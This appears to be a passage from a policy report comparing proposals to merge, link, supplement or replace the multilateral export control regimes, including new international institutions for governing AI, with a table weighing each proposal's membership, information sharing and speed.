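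Joyner (2003), a thesis, proposed a looser merger modelled on the World Trade Organization. A framework agreement would create a secretariat, a joint plenary and regular reviews of members' export controls, while each regime kept its own members, lists and specialists. Russia, for example, could join the framework and three of the regimes without joining the Australia Group. Members would still admit newcomers by consensus but could change control lists by a large or weighted majority. A panel of independent experts would judge complaints, and its findings would stand unless every member voted to overturn them.

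Joyner (2004), in *Restructuring the Multilateral Export Control Regime System*, doubted that governments would soon accept treaty obligations in a matter so close to national security, and thought a precise political promise could work better than a vague legal one. The only penalty for breaking it would be an official condemnation, and Joyner argued that the added formality would not seriously challenge state sovereignty. Governments have evidently not been persuaded, since all four regimes still decide by consensus.

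Joyner's design handles the regimes' different memberships better than a full merger would. It helps less with sharing warnings, because Russia would see anything members shared in the joint plenary. The Australia Group's participants would therefore still have reason to withhold their most sensitive information.

### A standing procedure for talks

Brockmann proposes a much smaller change:

1. Technologies such as 3D printing, robotics and AI concern several regimes, but each regime discusses them separately.
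2. Talks between regimes have improved experts' understanding and, in the case of 3D printing, helped to prevent conflicting controls.
3. These talks take so much time and political effort to arrange that they are rare, and incompatible mandates can waste the investment.
4. The regimes should therefore adopt a standard procedure that they can reuse for each new topic.

Under the procedure, the chair of a technical group or a secretariat would be responsible for preparing each meeting, and members would set a modest goal that all of them consider worthwhile. This format might suit AI. For instance, experts from the Australia Group and Wassenaar could compare ways of testing whether a model gives dangerous help, without naming the company whose model had failed.

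Some members have resisted formal procedures because they take more time and staff than private talks among a few delegations. Brockmann responds that a reusable procedure would speed things up, which is more plausible for later meetings than for the first.

This proposal requires little of governments compared with the others, but it would probably achieve the least. Brockmann expects such meetings to remain "the exception, rather than a common occurrence". Wassenaar's informal technical contacts with two other regimes have continued since then, but there is no public evidence that they have resolved the dispute over machine tools.

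### A club of like-minded suppliers

Russia's vetoes have made a smaller group more attractive. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, sets out the case. Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation, argues that:

1. Regimes have no value in themselves and deserve support only while they improve security.
2. The nuclear, chemical and biological regimes still do, because even rival powers would rather that fewer states had such weapons.
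3. Wassenaar and the MTCR rest on an outdated assumption that the major states can trade fairly freely with one another while withholding technology from a few "rogue" states. The main threats now come from China and Russia, and Russia can block decisions in both regimes.
4. A few like-minded states that lead in a technology can agree on controls more quickly and deny it to these rivals.
5. Such states should therefore form "sub-regimes" alongside the existing ones.

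For chips, Ford suggests a new group made up of the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain. Such a group could bring in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips but belongs to none of the four existing export control regimes.

The idea is older than Russia's invasion of Ukraine. USINFO (2001) reported that the 2001 study group also wanted a "coalition of the willing", whose members would apply identical, stricter controls to outsiders and trade more freely among themselves. More recently, Wolf and Weinstein called for an additional regime led by a core group of allies, partly because the four existing regimes cannot deal with human rights. CSET's *A New Export Control Regime for the 21st Century* describes the proposed regime's members as "techno-democracies". CSIS's *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* weighs five options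 and favours an "Economic and Technology Security Regime", but concedes that their drawbacks make it hard to identify a clear best choice.

Salazar (2024) makes a milder proposal in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. Like-minded suppliers would coordinate formally but keep all four regimes, where they would still need to negotiate with China and Russia. They could also discuss matters the regimes do not cover, such as investment in sensitive industries.

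Most of these clubs are modelled on COCOM, the Cold War embargo group. Ford calls it arguably the most successful export control regime in history, but doubts that its success can be fully repeated, because China is already technologically sophisticated and innovates for itself. The Soviet blockade of Berlin also helped unite COCOM's founders, according to a China-US Focus article on whether a similar framework is feasible today. The United States helped hold the group together by threatening sanctions against countries that assisted the Soviet Union.

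Even COCOM's members changed their views of their adversaries. Until 1972 they restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, yet by 1983 they classed China as a "friendly, nonaligned country". A new club would face similar changes of policy, and these can come suddenly, as when the American chip rule of January 2025 divided EU members into two groups.

Without a shared export control regime, allies can undercut one another's controls. In 2003 Beck and Gahlaut cited reports that Germany and Sweden had let the Chinese firm SMIC buy electron-beam machines for making chips, although the United States routinely barred its own companies from selling SMIC such machines.

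A club might also restrain its most powerful member. Dallas, a professor quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *New export control regime could reduce trade tensions counter China professor says* (2022), argued that having to get allies' agreement would narrow controls to the items that really matter. China would then face more stable and transparent rules than those the United States sets alone. Someone who wants to deny China as much technology as possible would see this as a drawback.

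### A universal agreement

In 2004, after the exposure of the Khan network, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the existing export control system "completely busted". Anthony and Bauer (2005), in *Transfer controls*, record the argument:

1. Countries outside the regimes can now export sensitive technology. ElBaradei named India, Pakistan, Malaysia and Israel.
2. The existing system is a "gentlemen's agreement" that binds nobody, and even some members fail to control their companies.
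3. Export controls should therefore become universal and binding by treaty, while preserving every state's right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The sponsors of China's resolutions at the United Nations also want a universal system, but they think suppliers restrict exports too much, whereas ElBaradei thought too many exports escaped control. Support for the resolutions rose by ten votes to 88 in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute paper. But a vote for universal rules does not settle their content, and supporters of tighter controls would write a very different treaty from supporters of looser ones.

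Salazar thinks universal membership would never work, because if every supplier and transit country joined, their political quarrels would crowd out the technical work. Some of the states that voted for China's 2022 resolution were also under UN sanctions over weapons programmes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a large membership need not stop a regime from updating its control list. Almost every state belongs to the convention, yet its parties added Novichok agents to its schedules despite an initial objection from Russia, which they could have outvoted. The Wassenaar Arrangement has far fewer members, but they cannot outvote an objector. The voting rule may therefore matter more than the number of members.

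A universal list would be easiest to negotiate for nuclear, chemical and biological items, which treaties already restrict, and hardest for most of the items the Wassenaar Arrangement covers.

The Security Council could attach a model control list to Resolution 1540, which would not require a new treaty. Small governments would have an official list to copy. However, Russia, China, the United States, France and Britain could each veto the proposal, and someone would have to keep the list up to date.

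Governments would share little intelligence through either version. If a universal body had existed when agencies were investigating Khan, its warnings would also have gone to Pakistan's government.

### New institutions for AI

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a new body on the model of the IAEA. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, describe the proposal, which António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported. In outline:

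1. AI systems above some level of capability could endanger security everywhere.
2. The IAEA shows that an international authority can inspect a technology with both peaceful and military uses.
3. Companies and governments that pursue such systems should therefore submit to an authority that can audit them, enforce safety standards and restrict dangerous deployments.

Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that one body could do everything AI requires:

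1. Governments need to understand the science, set standards, share the benefits and protect collective security, all at the same time.
2. These tasks need different participants. Some call for every state, some for a small coalition, and others for companies as well as governments.
3. Treaties take too long, so much of the early work will have to rely on non-binding agreements.
4. Governments should therefore expect several linked institutions, and plan how these will fit together.

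They also question how far the nuclear model applies. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so countries that wanted reactors had to accept their conditions. A country that dislikes Western conditions on AI may be able to turn to China. In March 2024 Klein and Patrick expected safeguards on AI to be weaker than nuclear ones, because AI was less clearly linked to catastrophic weapons. Governments may judge that link differently now that models have found weaknesses in encryption.

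Klein and Patrick acknowledge that a loose set of institutions can leave gaps, duplicate work and let governments choose whichever forum suits them. The export control regimes have all these problems. Klein and Patrick recommend negotiating shared principles at the start, but this would help only if the principles were specific. Governments already agree in general terms that they should not help anyone build a chemical weapon, yet a warning about a toxin can still fail to reach most of them.

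Several AI institutions already exist or are being set up. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others. Neither report lists the United States among the founders.

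The chair's statement from that week's conference, reprinted as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), gives the reasoning behind WAICO:

1. AI's resources and benefits are unevenly distributed, and developing countries risk falling behind.
2. Every country should have equal rights and opportunities in AI, and a say in its rules.
3. An organization open to all, which respects each country's sovereignty, should therefore help developing countries to build and govern AI.

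These are aims for sharing AI, and the statement gives WAICO no power to inspect a developer or license an export. The conference separately called for emergency response mechanisms and for AI to remain under human control. WAICO could in principle pass warnings to countries like Brazil that do not receive them now. But most of the dangerous findings of 2026 came from American companies, and the US government would be reluctant to send them to an organization that includes Russia and China. Developing countries that join may gain training and technology, which the export control regimes were never meant to provide.

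The statement also expresses concern about the fragmentation of AI governance and backs the UN's dialogue among governments and its international scientific panel. With these initiatives and WAICO, AI governance is already developing as Klein and Patrick expected.

### The case for leaving the regimes apart

The present arrangement has serious defenders too. Beck and Gahlaut reported, and rejected, the views of officials who ran the regimes, while Ford and Salazar both want to keep at least some of them. Put together, the argument runs:

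1. Centrifuges, pathogens and missiles require different expertise, and specialists do their best work in a forum of their own.
2. Because the regimes are separate, a dispute that paralyses one leaves the others free to act.
3. A merged regime that kept consensus would give every member a veto over every subject. One that voted would produce rules that outvoted suppliers might ignore.
4. Governments can already combine the lists in national law, so exporters do not need a single regime to have a single list.
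5. Governments should therefore improve each regime and leave the four separate.

Recent events strongly support the claim that keeping the regimes separate contains damage. While Russia was blocking additions to the Wassenaar lists, the Australia Group, in which Russia has no vote, kept updating its lists. The Australia Group also met in 2018, when the MTCR held no plenary. In a single regime run by consensus, Russia could have demanded concessions on chipmaking equipment in return for allowing an entry on pathogens.

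Some American and European officials told Beck and Gahlaut that the Australia Group was the most effective regime because Russia was not in it. Salazar likewise finds it more efficient than the others because the West's strategic competitors never joined. Keeping the regimes separate preserves this advantage, but without Russia and China as members, the group has no leverage over their suppliers.

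An expert on rotor vibration has little to contribute to a discussion of viruses. That is a good argument against some mergers, but it doesn't rule out Joyner's framework, which would leave the specialists in their own committees with their own lists. Beck and Gahlaut also suspected that some officials were defending their own jobs and routines. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the argument about expertise.

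General-purpose AI provides arguments both for keeping the regimes separate and for joining them up. Only nuclear experts can judge whether a model's advice on centrifuges is any good, and only biologists can judge its advice on toxins, so testing needs the specialists whom the regimes bring together. But one developer may discover both dangers in the same week, and keeping the regimes separate stops warnings as well as disputes from spreading between them.

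*Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* notes that membership in all four regimes has largely stagnated since the 2010s. Keeping the regimes separate would be easier to justify if each were gradually admitting the suppliers it lacks.

### How the proposals compare

The table assumes that governments adopt each proposal roughly as its supporters describe it.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Who is left out | What information could flow | How fast a new technology could be added |
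|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged regime | Every founding member at first; later a majority | States that refuse the new rules or fail the entry review | Refusals and approvals, to all members | Probably faster than now, after years of negotiation to set it up |
| Standing procedure for talks | All members of each regime taking part | Non-members, as now | Technical assessments, but little about buyers | Usually two to four years, as now |
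| Like-minded club | Only the states that join | China, Russia and most developing countries | Potentially the most, including intelligence | One to two years on the EU's record so far |
| Universal treaty | Nearly all states to create it; perhaps two-thirds to change a list | Nobody in principle | Lists and general advice | About twenty months if it works like the chemical convention |
| List under Resolution 1540 | Nine Security Council members, with no veto | Nobody, but most states have no vote | Lists and general advice | Quickly if the permanent members agree; otherwise never |
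| Single AI authority | At least the United States and China | States that refuse inspection | Test and inspection results | Unknown; it would need a treaty first |
| Several AI institutions | The members of each | Varies with the institution | Scientific findings widely; dangerous ones narrowly | Quickly for voluntary standards; slowly for binding rules |
| Separate regimes, as now | All members of the regime concerned | Different states in each regime | Refusals and some intelligence, within each regime | Usually two to four years |

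In almost every row of the table, wider membership means less information sharing. Governments share the most in small groups of close partners, but such a group cannot warn the supplier in Brazil. A universal body could reach that supplier, but it would have little to pass on that Brazilian officials did not already know.

Governments could adopt many of the proposals together. The clubs that Ford and Salazar propose would operate alongside the existing regimes, and Brockmann's procedure could connect regimes whatever else governments did. The main exception is a full merger, which is incompatible with proposals that keep the regimes separate.

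### Where the proposals disagree about facts

A club of like-minded states makes sense only if controls can work without China's cooperation, and the evidence on that differs by technology. The Netherlands can keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of Chinese chip factories whether or not Beijing cooperates. With large military drones, by contrast, competition from China and Israel helped persuade the United States to relax its own export policy. Controls seem to work without a country's cooperation while it cannot make the product, and to lose much of their effect once it can export it.

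AI chips are an intermediate case. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips, which suggests that foreign suppliers still had some leverage. Yet years of American chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing strong, competitive open models. This evidence is not enough to tell how far Chinese developers would have got without the controls, which is what a government deciding whether to join a club would most want to know.

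Salazar's warning about a parallel market concerns a later stage, when outsiders supply one another under their own guidelines. The drone trade makes this a reasonable inference, but Salazar gives no figures for the size of such a market. Ford gives a more hopeful example from an older kind of control. Proliferators such as North Korea and Iran have increasingly bought components just below the listed thresholds, apparently because listed items had become harder to get. The controls changed what these buyers ordered but did not end their programmes.

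The case for a merger or a universal treaty rests on the assumption that suppliers behave better once they are members. Russia's record casts doubt on this. It sent nuclear fuel to India while a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, according to Salazar, recently exchanged missile and drone technology with Iran and North Korea while a member of the MTCR. Anthony and Bauer report that members of Khan's network also worked from countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a government's membership does not guarantee that it controls its own companies.

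Governments may change their export control rules to join a regime. When China sought to join the MTCR, experts from 15 member countries met a Chinese delegation in February 2004 and found the export control documents it presented consistent with international standards. They remained unsure about enforcement, because Chinese companies were still cooperating with missile programmes of concern, including Iran's. The hope of membership may therefore have improved China's export control law before it affected what Chinese companies traded. The members did not admit China, so they never found out whether admission would have done more.
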